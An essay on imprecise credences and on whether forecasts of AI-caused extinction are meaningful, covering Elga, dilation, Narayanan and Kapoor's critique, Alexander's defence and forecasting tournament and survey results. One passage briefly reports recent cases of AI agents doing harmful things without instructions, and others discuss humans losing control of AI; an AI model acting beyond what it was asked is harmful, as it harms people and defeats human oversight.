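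Howard Raiffa, a Harvard decision theorist who was himself inclined to make the common choices, argued that they are a mistake. Suppose a fair coin decides which pair of bets is played. One plan is to make the common choices, betting on red after heads and on black or yellow after tails. The opposite plan is to bet on black after heads and on red or yellow after tails. Whatever the colour of the ball, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin. If the ball is black, for example, the common plan wins on tails and the opposite plan wins on heads. Both plans therefore have a 50% chance of winning, so it is hard to see why anyone should prefer the common one.

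Ellsberg replied that Raiffa had changed the problem. The reply has some merit, because the coin removes the unknown odds that people were trying to avoid. But Raiffa's argument is good against anyone who defends the common choices as the most likely way to win.

### A set of probabilities

When someone has an imprecise credence, their beliefs are represented by a set of probability functions rather than one. Each function is a complete and coherent list of credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each have definite opinions. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3. One gives black 0 and yellow 2/3, another gives each 1/3, a third gives black 2/3 and yellow 0, and others fall in between.

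The person's credences in black and in yellow therefore each range from 0% to 67%. In every member of the set, the two add up to 67%, which the ranges alone don't show. A person who judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning will make the common choices, since 33% is better than 0% and 67% is better than 33%.

Adam Elga (2010) rejects ranges in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but he gives an example that makes them look attractive. A stranger pulls three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should an onlooker be that the next object will be toothpaste? The onlooker has no relevant statistics, and no symmetry that would allow them to use the principle of indifference. It would be odd to insist on a single number such as 54%, and natural to give a range such as 10% to 80%. Defenders of imprecise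 credences say that more time or a faster computer wouldn't help, because the evidence is too unspecific to justify one number.

A set of functions can represent several attitudes that a single number can't.

- **Being undecided.** Someone might be unable to choose between a $100 ticket on toothpaste and a $100 ticket on a ball from an urn in which 45% of the balls are white. If they valued the tickets equally, raising one prize to $101 would settle it. If they are undecided, the extra dollar may not help. Cox's theorem excludes this attitude by assuming that any two beliefs can be compared.
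- **Declining both sides of a bet.** A person with a single credence who cares only about the expected winnings will find at least one side of any bet acceptable. A person with a range may reasonably want neither.
- **Not knowing how two events are connected.** Suppose someone is 60% confident of one event and 70% confident of another. Multiplying gives 42% for both, but only if the events are independent. Without that assumption, the probability of both could be anything from 30% to 60%.
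- **Ignorance that doesn't depend on the description.** In the cube factory, indifference gave three different answers for length, area and volume. If the set contains every possible function, the range is 0% to 100% in all three cases.

One objection to using a range is that 10% to 80% has two exact ends, so it replaces one exact number with two. The answer in the encyclopedia is that every model of belief is a simplification and should be only as complicated as people need. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, treats imprecise credence as a case of vagueness. On that view, asking for the exact end of a range might be like asking for the exact height at which a person becomes tall.

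Ranges are also hard to score. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule giving a single numerical score can make people with imprecise credences expect to score best by reporting exactly what they believe. A forecasting tournament that accepted ranges therefore could not reward honesty the way a tournament for single probabilities can.

### When evidence widens the range

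People with imprecise credences usually learn by applying Bayes' rule to every function in the set. If the onlooker finds evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of toothpaste, the range of 10% to 80% becomes about 53% to 98%.

If the range starts at 0% to 100%, evidence never changes it. Probability functions that start at 0% or 100% stay there, and the ones in between fill the whole range after any finite Bayes factor. According to the encyclopedia, some philosophers conclude that nobody should start from complete ignorance. This seems right, but the person then has to choose where the range begins and ends. When evidence is scarce, that choice may matter as much as the choice of a single prior.

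A range can even widen no matter what the person learns, which philosophers call dilation. Roger White devised an example that can be adapted to the stranger's bag. A friend looks inside and sees what the next object is. She paints over both sides of a fair coin so nobody else can tell heads from tails. She writes "toothpaste" on one side and "not toothpaste" on the other, making sure the true description is on the heads side. She tosses the coin, and it lands with "toothpaste" facing up. How confident should an onlooker be that it landed heads?

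Before seeing the word, the onlooker's credence in heads was exactly 50%. Now the coin shows heads if the next object is toothpaste and tails if it isn't. If t is a credence in toothpaste, the calculation for each function in the set is:

- P(heads and "toothpaste" faces up) = t/2
- P("toothpaste" faces up) = t/2 + (1 − t)/2 = 1/2
- P(heads, given that "toothpaste" faces up) = t

The onlooker's credence in toothpaste ranges from 10% to 80%, so their credence in heads now has the same range. If "not toothpaste" had landed facing up, their credence in heads would have ranged from 20% to 90%. The onlooker knew before the toss that their precise credence in heads would become a wide range whichever side landed facing up.

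White thinks this shows that something is wrong with imprecise credences. The onlooker can't judge whether the word is true, so seeing it seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. And if they know their credence will widen, why is it 50% now? Dilation also casts doubt on the principle that free information is worth having, because someone who would bet on heads before the toss might refuse after seeing the word.

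Defenders reply that the word is relevant to anyone whose credence in toothpaste isn't exactly 50%. Someone who was 80% confident of toothpaste should now be 80% confident of heads. People with different opinions about the bag would all have given heads 50% before the toss and would disagree after it, without any of them reasoning badly. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar effects arise in a much broader class of theories. Bradley and Steele consider in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* whether to change the rule for learning or to restrict which sets of functions are reasonable.

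These replies make dilation much less strange, but it still counts against the idea that a wider range simply means less evidence, since the onlooker has just gained evidence.

### Two coins at fifty percent

Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times and found it fair gives heads a probability of 50%. So does someone who knows nothing about a coin except that it might be biased either way. Defenders of imprecise credences say these two people are in different states of belief, and that the second should have a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

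In the same Astral Codex Ten essay that discusses the Mars landing, Scott Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and doesn't have to describe how much someone knows. He compares it to answering no when asked whether vaccines cause autism and again when asked whether drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of excellent studies support the first answer, while the second rests only on the fact that nobody has ever suggested a link and it would be odd if there were one. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask that separately.

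Bayesians can also point out that the two people would respond differently to evidence. In the table, the second person starts by giving every possible bias equal weight.

| Tosses seen | Next toss heads, known fair coin | Next toss heads, unknown coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One head | 50% | 67% |
| Ten heads in a row | 50% | 92% |

The philosopher Brian Skyrms called this property resilience. A credence is resilient if new evidence would hardly change it. Resilience matters because someone whose credence could easily change has more reason to investigate before acting. Alexander accepts that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars landings, rain or coins. A forecaster who puts extinction at 10% can add that a year of new research might easily change that estimate to 3% or 30%.

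A number with a remark like that would probably be as useful as a range to most readers of a forecast. But resilience doesn't justify the common choices in Ellsberg's example. Someone whose credence is 1/3 in red and 1/3 in black should value the two bets equally, even if the credence in black is far less resilient. The sharp Bayesian has to call the common choices a mistake or explain them another way, such as by suspicion of the person offering the bets.

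### A sure five dollars

Elga argues that no reasonable person can have imprecise credences, because there is no good account of how to act on them. He imagines someone who cares only about money and learns in advance that they will receive two offers in quick succession:

- **Bet A** loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B** wins $15 if it rains tomorrow and loses $10 if it doesn't.

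Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is clearly a mistake. If p is the credence in rain, the expected winnings are 15 − 25p dollars from bet A and 25p − 10 dollars from bet B. Bet A is worth taking when p is below 60%, and bet B when p is above 40%, so anyone who maximises expected winnings with a single credence will take at least one of them.

Now suppose the person's credence in rain ranges from 10% to 80%. Bet A then has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. The natural view is that the person may take or refuse either bet, so they may refuse both and miss a guaranteed $5.

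Elga considers several ways to avoid this result. People could use the midpoint of the range, 45%, but they would then have to value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, and they had objected to such exactness. Or refusing bet A could narrow a person's range to 60% to 80%, so that they will accept bet B. Elga objects that choosing what to do isn't evidence about the weather. By the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho would have to make a person more confident of rain.

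Finally, a rule could forbid refusing both bets in sequence, or abandoning a plan to take the second. Elga asks why someone who cares only about money should follow such a rule. Once that person has refused bet A, the possible gains and losses from bet B are the same as if nobody had offered bet A.

One answer is that a person can look ahead. Suppose they judge every option by its worst expected result. If they take bet A, they will then take bet B as well, because that turns a possible loss into a certain $5. If they refuse bet A, they will refuse bet B too and end up with nothing. So they take bet A, since $5 is better than nothing. Elga had claimed that rules of this type allow people to refuse both bets, but he accepts that he was wrong in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). He objects instead that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

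Others question the standard Elga sets. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* argues that Elga hasn't shown that imprecise models break his own principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the same reasoning would prove that any two goods can be compared. A person who can't rank two careers could also turn down a series of offers and end up worse off than necessary, but few people would conclude that every pair of careers must have an exact ranking.

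In July 2026, Vasco Grilo posted a summary of Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum under the same title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. A commenter called Evan replied that someone who knows both bets are coming can choose A, B, both or neither, and can rule out "neither" straight away because "both" is better in any weather. Evan later granted that this is close to the rule about sequences, so Elga's question about the second bet still applies to it.

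Elga shows that people with imprecise credences can't safely consider each choice separately, but this may not give the onlooker a reason to settle on a single probability for the toothpaste.

### Possibilities that nobody has listed

Grilo gives one reason the dispute matters to people who want to do good. According to one recent argument, people are unaware of so many possible consequences of their actions that impartial altruism can't justify preferring any action to any other. Grilo rejects the argument because it relies on imprecise credences.

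The problem of unawareness predates the present debate. Knight listed several sources of uncertainty and suggested adding events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them is hardly an error of judgment. Savage's small worlds do not include such events.

A Bayesian can add "something nobody has thought of" to the list of hypotheses and give it a probability. But applying Bayes' rule also requires saying how likely a new piece of evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, which is much harder. Using a set of probability functions doesn't solve this, because every function in the set covers the same hypotheses.

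Possibilities that a forecaster hasn't imagined are less of a problem for a broad claim. "AI causes human extinction by 2100" would be true however AI caused it, so the forecaster can allow for unimagined causes. They are harder to allow for when the forecaster is judging whether a particular policy would raise or lower the risk.

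## The view that probabilities of AI catastrophe are guesswork

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he puts the probability of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. The writer Amanda Shendruk replied in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that a figure like this is "a hunch with a percent sign". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, has himself estimated 10% to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anybody who gives such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess".

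Shendruk also calls the prediction meaningless, which is different from calling it poorly grounded. If someone who has never seen a lake guesses that it holds 4,000 fish, the guess is poorly grounded, but everyone knows what it means. Shendruk's reasons are that AI has never caused an extinction, that there is no agreed method for estimating the risk, and that the estimates vary enormously. These are good reasons to call the estimates poorly grounded, but they don't show that the estimates are meaningless.

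### Three ways to convince a sceptic

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most detailed case of this kind in July 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments relying on such forecasts, but not to researchers making them or companies using them. They write that if they announced an 80% probability that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. They think people forget to ask for evidence about AI because most probabilities come from some sound method, so a number seems more trustworthy than a word.

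Narayanan and Kapoor recognise three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic. One is induction, or reasoning from past cases, as when a car insurer predicts a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%, which is accurate enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to predict this way, as the example of a country leaving the eurozone showed. They consider extinction from AI much harder still. People have compared it with the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it.

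Another way is deduction, or calculating from a model of how something works. A poker player who can see five cards, four of them hearts, knows that 9 of the 47 unseen cards are hearts. The probability that the next card is a heart is therefore 19%, and the player doesn't need records of past games to work this out.

Narayanan and Kapoor think these methods succeed for only one extinction risk, asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can see how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that each tenfold increase in energy makes an impact eight times rarer. Astronomers could then estimate that an impact a thousand times as powerful as a yearly one happens about once in 512 years, even if nobody had ever seen one. Data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics show how large an impact would have to be to fill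 the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. The corresponding models for AI rest on much weaker assumptions. Several are based on the assumption that a machine as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain, and on a guess at how much that is. Even a correct estimate of that amount wouldn't show whether people would lose control of the machine.

A commenter on the essay adds that an asteroid estimate normally describes what would happen if nobody intervened. AI has no such baseline, the commenter argues, because people create the danger, and companies work to make their systems controllable as part of building a good product. The commenter concludes that probabilities are useless here. That goes too far, since a forecaster can give one probability of extinction if governments restrict AI development and another if they don't. But a single figure without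 such a condition is hard to use.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on other kinds of questions doesn't make up for a forecaster's inability to explain an estimate, because success in predicting elections wouldn't make anyone believable about aliens. They also calculate that normal scoring would almost never expose a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks. They conclude that such estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that forecasters gave in a 2022 tournament on extinction and found few models and much speculation, including the idea that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and wipe out humanity by accident.

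Narayanan and Kapoor's alien example supports their argument less than it seems to. A reader who rejects an 80% chance of an alien landing is relying on a low credence of their own, although they have no past landings to count and no reliable theory of alien behaviour. They have used rough evidence, such as the great distances between stars, to reach a judgment good enough to rule out 80%. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the usual comparisons provide no information. The record of nuclear accidents, for example, is some evidence of how well organisations control dangerous technology. But it can't show whether the risk from AI is nearer 1% or 10%, and that limitation is enough for their case.

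### Why the estimates might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are inflated, for four main reasons:

- People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world. Anyone who thinks it is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will change the world for the worse.
- Among people who work on AI safety, stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause.
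- Many forecasters belong to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction is common, and people with such worries may be more likely to take up forecasting.
- Some scoring rules punish underestimates of rare events very severely. Under the logarithmic rule, which Metaculus uses, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens loses infinitely many points. Someone who is unsure may therefore prefer the high end of their range.

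If election forecasters shared a bias towards incumbents, a few elections would reveal it. No similar series of outcomes can correct a shared bias about extinction. Combining forecasts doesn't remove the bias if most forecasters share it.

The first three reasons are plausible, but they don't show how large the bias is. Selection could also work the other way, since someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason not to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are also reasons to expect underestimates, but find them less persuasive. They leave them out because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but anyone who wants the most accurate estimate has to consider errors in both directions.

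The argument about scoring is weaker. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of some disaster is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Under the logarithmic rule, they get the best expected score by reporting the average, 3.7%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in a footnote that the middle value, 1%, may be closer to what we mean by a person's true belief. But if the forecaster faced many separate risks like this one, they should expect about 3.7% of the disasters to happen, so 3.7% is accurate and 1% would be an underestimate. A forecaster also couldn't lose points for underestimating the risk of extinction, because no one would survive to be scored.

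### What they have written since

Narayanan and Kapoor repeat this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They write that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". They add that the effects of policies are just as uncertain, so nobody can be sure whether a given restriction would reduce the danger or increase it.

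Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, think technical progress in AI is easier to predict than its effects on society, a distinction the first essay made only briefly. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Extinction depends on both, because the technology has to become capable enough and people have to fail to control it.

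The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) accepts that criminals and hostile states could misuse AI, and that cyberattacks might become much harder to defend against for a time, but Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities in it. They didn't respond directly to Hubinger's figure after his statement in September 2026, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). They published an essay on ways to limit the damage if AI systems turn out to have goals that differ from people's.

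In 2024, they wrote that there was little evidence that could change anyone's beliefs about the risk. That part of their case is weaker now. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes great advances within a single year in how well AI systems act on their own, carry out cyberattacks and speed up AI research, as well as recent cases of AI agents doing harmful things without instructions. Such news is more likely if AI is hard to control than if it is easy to control, so a forecaster can reasonably revise their estimate in response, although how much more likely it is remains a matter of judgment.

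### Criticism instead of credences

A separate objection comes from critical rationalists, who follow Karl Popper in holding that people learn by guessing at explanations and then looking for mistakes in them. They include the physicist David Deutsch and the researchers Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg. Masrani uses Bayesian statistics in his machine learning work and accepts the numbers when data constrain them. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, a letter to a Bayesian friend, he objects to using numbers that no count or simulation supports.

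Masrani criticizes a passage in which the philosopher Toby Ord, relying on the overall view of experts, starts from about a one in two chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too, and that the chance is 0.00001%. A heckler then claims to be a better expert than either of them and gives a chance over a thousand times greater than one half, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed one. Masrani argues that anyone can defend any number this way, and that nobody learns anything from the exchange.

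He is right that a probability given without reasons is a poor argument, but so is an unexplained assertion that something will or won't happen. Two experts who said only "it will happen" and "it won't" would learn as little from each other as two who exchanged only numbers. Either pair would need to ask for each other's reasons.

Masrani also offers a different way to make decisions, which is to think of possible actions, criticise them as hard as possible, and choose the one that survives. When a friend asked whether to quit his job, comparing the expected value of quitting and staying seemed useless to Masrani, so he asked whether the friend could go part-time, take leave or change something about the work. He reasons the same way about AI. He first decided to do nothing about the risk, but other people's criticisms persuaded him that this was a mistake, and he now thinks the problem deserves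 time and money.

This is good advice for finding options, since someone who starts by multiplying probabilities may well miss the best one. It is less helpful when several options remain after criticism. No argument refutes buying travel insurance, or going without it. The sensible choice depends on how likely a loss is, and the criticism "that will hardly ever happen" already includes a rough probability. Masrani advises continuing to criticise until one option remains, but a traveller has to decide before the trip starts.

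*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of podcast interviews, supports part of his view. It used language models to extract the chains of reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about causes and about what will happen, and rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun thinks the danger is overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control such systems permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Their reasons are far more informative than their estimates of the risk. But neither can refute the other's forecasts yet, so criticism alone doesn't remove the need to judge how likely each forecast is.

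### Whether one-off probabilities mean anything

Some of the critical rationalists' arguments go further and imply that credences about one-off events are meaningless, or at least uninformative about the event. Masrani agrees with frequentists that a single event has no objective probability. A Bayesian can accept this, since a credence is meant to express a degree of belief rather than an objective probability.

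Deutsch, whom Masrani quotes at length, argues that attempts to define probability are circular. If we define it as rational belief, and rational belief as belief that makes people unlikely to lose bets, we still have to explain "unlikely". The Dutch book argument avoids this circle because it concerns a guaranteed loss, but it doesn't show why we should assign a 50% probability to a coin landing heads. Deutsch's objection applies equally to coins and weather forecasts, so it is no special reason to distrust probabilities about AI.

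Masrani next argues that a good forecasting record is evidence about the forecaster and not about the future. In 2019, Scott Alexander made 37 predictions at 80% confidence, and 31 of them (84%) came true. Masrani says that pub quiz questions would have shown equally well whether Alexander's feelings of confidence are reliable. But information about a forecaster can also be information about the event. If it rains on 80% of the days when a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, someone who hears that forecast has a good reason to take an umbrella. Masrani's argument does show that people need some reason to trust a forecaster on the kind of question at hand, and a good record on quizzes or elections is a weak reason to trust anyone about extinction.

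Finally, Masrani doubts forecasts of anything that depends on future knowledge. Halley's comet will return whatever people discover, but Thomas Malthus's prediction of mass starvation failed because of what people learned later. Masrani groups superintelligent AI with starvation. The distinction is useful, but it can't rule out every forecast of this kind. Kokotajlo's technical predictions were accurate even though they depended on discoveries that nobody had made in 2021.

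### A number that works like a probability

Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published earlier in 2024, had answered the charge that such probabilities are meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him in principle and that their own objection is empirical.

Alexander's main example is Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. Suppose a client asks whether Joe Biden will be impeached, and they say 17%. Events they give 17% happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters and prediction markets would independently arrive at a similar figure, and the figure changes by a sensible amount after relevant news. An oil trader who used it would make more money over the years than one who used a random number. Alexander concludes that 17% is special in a way that 38% is not, and that we may as well call a number the chance of an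 event if it behaves like one in every way. He then gives his own figure of 20% for AI destroying humanity before 2100, and asks readers to treat it the same way.

The argument works for impeachment and shows that a one-off event can have a useful probability, but it doesn't fully apply to the 20%. Nobody can check whether Alexander's forecasts of extinction are calibrated, other careful forecasters arrive at very different numbers, and no trader can profit from the right one. Alexander can still revise the figure sensibly in response to news. The 20% is therefore meaningful as a report of what he expects, but it mostly lacks the kind of evidence that makes 17% a better estimate than 38%.

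Alexander also denies that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. He compares saying that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% probability of catastrophe to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. Neither statement is an argument, he says, but a listener learns from each that knowledgeable people have found some arguments convincing. This fairly answers the objection that quoting Bengio is a logical mistake. But the comparison makes the AI figure seem more reliable than it is, because climatologists mostly agree and have measurements that others can check. When equally well-informed people give 1% and 20%, the listener mainly learns that he needs to read their arguments.

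Narayanan and Kapoor dispute Alexander's claim that numbers communicate better than words. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by saying that she was a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that experts turn vague fears into numbers, and policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague fears. Axios makes a similar point about Hubinger's figure, saying that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, but almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% risk of disaster.

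People clearly do misread numbers. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that Khan's figure is about a thousand times higher than one they would call techno-optimistic, which puts their limit for techno-optimism at roughly 0.015%. Without the numbers, they and Khan could all have called themselves optimists without noticing how much they disagreed.

### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that they make forecasts too, but in words. For instance, they expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much. This is a good question, because if the future of AI is too uncertain to support a 10% forecast of catastrophe, it is also too uncertain to support much confidence that restrictions would backfire.

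Narayanan and Kapoor say the 2022 tournament might produce different numbers if someone repeated it. Hickman considers this an advantage, because changes in a forecast show how people are responding to events. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% probability that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure was 45% in late January and reached 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February.

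The example shows that a changing forecast of a one-off event can be a valuable warning. But it is a single success, and the outcome was known within three months. If forecasters' probability of extinction from AI rose from 34% to 70%, nobody could tell so quickly whether they had noticed something real or were only following each other.

Hickman also imagines two people who disagree about extinction from AI. One gives it a probability of one in a million and the other 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had thought such an attack only 1% likely, moves to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had thought it 80% likely, moves only to 10.2%. Comparing these changes shows what each person expected, which the words "unlikely" and "worrying" would have hidden.

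The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. Someone who thinks the attack is 1% likely, and would put extinction at one in a thousand if it happened, must put the overall chance of extinction at one in 100,000 or more. That is at least ten times the sceptic's stated figure of one in a million. The sceptic has to raise that figure or lower one of the other two. Nobody could have found this mistake if the sceptic had said "almost certainly not" before the attack and "still very unlikely" after it. The worried person's figures are consistent, but that doesn't make the 10% estimate any better grounded.

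## What forecasters say about AI catastrophe and why they do not converge

Between June and October 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued about how likely humanity is to die out. About half were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and the rest were experts, mostly on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or extinction risk in general. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good shared estimates, but the two groups finished almost as far apart as they began.

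### Four months of argument

The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Everyone could then revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers formed new teams that mixed the two groups.
4. Each mixed team read another team's summary of its forecasts and reasons, and its members could revise once more.

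The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the tournament rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the tournament also gave bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and correctly predicted what others would say.

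The median forecasts for human extinction caused by AI were as follows. The last row comes from a separate survey of 912 college graduates.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

Forecasters within each group disagreed enormously, which the medians don't show. Among the superforecasters, the highest forecast for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding those who answered zero. The 29 AI experts' forecasts were closer together, but even without two outliers they ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. For experts and superforecasters combined, again excluding zeros, the middle 90% of forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

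*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median estimate of the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The groups differed most over AI and least over nuclear war. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile civilisation is, or how well governments cope with danger, rather than about AI in particular.

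Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing the evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate does suggest a bias, but the difference between long-run and short-run forecasts is weaker evidence, because anyone who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive late would make the same kind of forecasts.

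Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in the comments on the institute's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. Another doubted that written comment threads could change minds on such complicated subjects. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts may also have been unusual from the start, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

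In a later study with a better format, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither group moved substantially towards the other, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

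### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as a disaster that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. With today's population, that means over 800 million deaths. Panellists gave the probability of such a catastrophe from AI under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

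| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 15% probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share of the risk falls to about 30%.

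The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a probability of 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters therefore take harm from AI seriously, and the low probabilities they gave in 2022 for extinction seem to reflect doubt that a disaster would grow large enough to kill everyone.

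The 2% and 10% figures are each the probability of catastrophe in a particular scenario, not the overall probability. If someone accepted both figures and thought the two scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities, their overall probability would be 6%. If they thought one scenario was more likely than the other, it could be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

### Votes reported as probabilities

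In the panel's first wave, experts predicted what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that a slow, moderate or rapid progress scenario best matched what had happened. The average prediction was 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. In November 2025, the institute reported these figures as the chances the average expert gave to the scenarios themselves, but they are predicted shares of panellists, so they do not supply the missing credences.

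A predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and that most of the others will choose "moderate". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that AI will advance so dramatically that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both expect "rapid" to get 23% of the votes on average, but the first is sure that it won't be the most popular choice, while the second gives it a 23% chance. Similarly, an election candidate with a predicted 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

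A co-author of the report defended the method, arguing that a panel's collective judgment can stand in for a fact that is hard to measure directly. That is a reasonable way to settle a vague question, but it doesn't tell us how confident the experts were about the result. In December 2025, after critics pointed this out, the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Anyone who used the old figures to combine the two rows of the 2026 table would be treating votes as credences.

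### What counts as doom

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about a broader event than extinction. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, gives the exact wording of three questions, which the survey assigned to researchers at random:

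- The probability that AI advances will at some point cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%.
- The probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome. The median was 10%.
- The probability that AI advances cause the outcome within the next 100 years. The median was 5%.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to this outcome, so the second probability shouldn't be higher than the first. No researcher contradicted themselves, because different people answered each question, but mentioning a particular cause seems to have made the outcome look more likely. In the same survey, wording affected dates even more. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, they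 didn't reach 50% until 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

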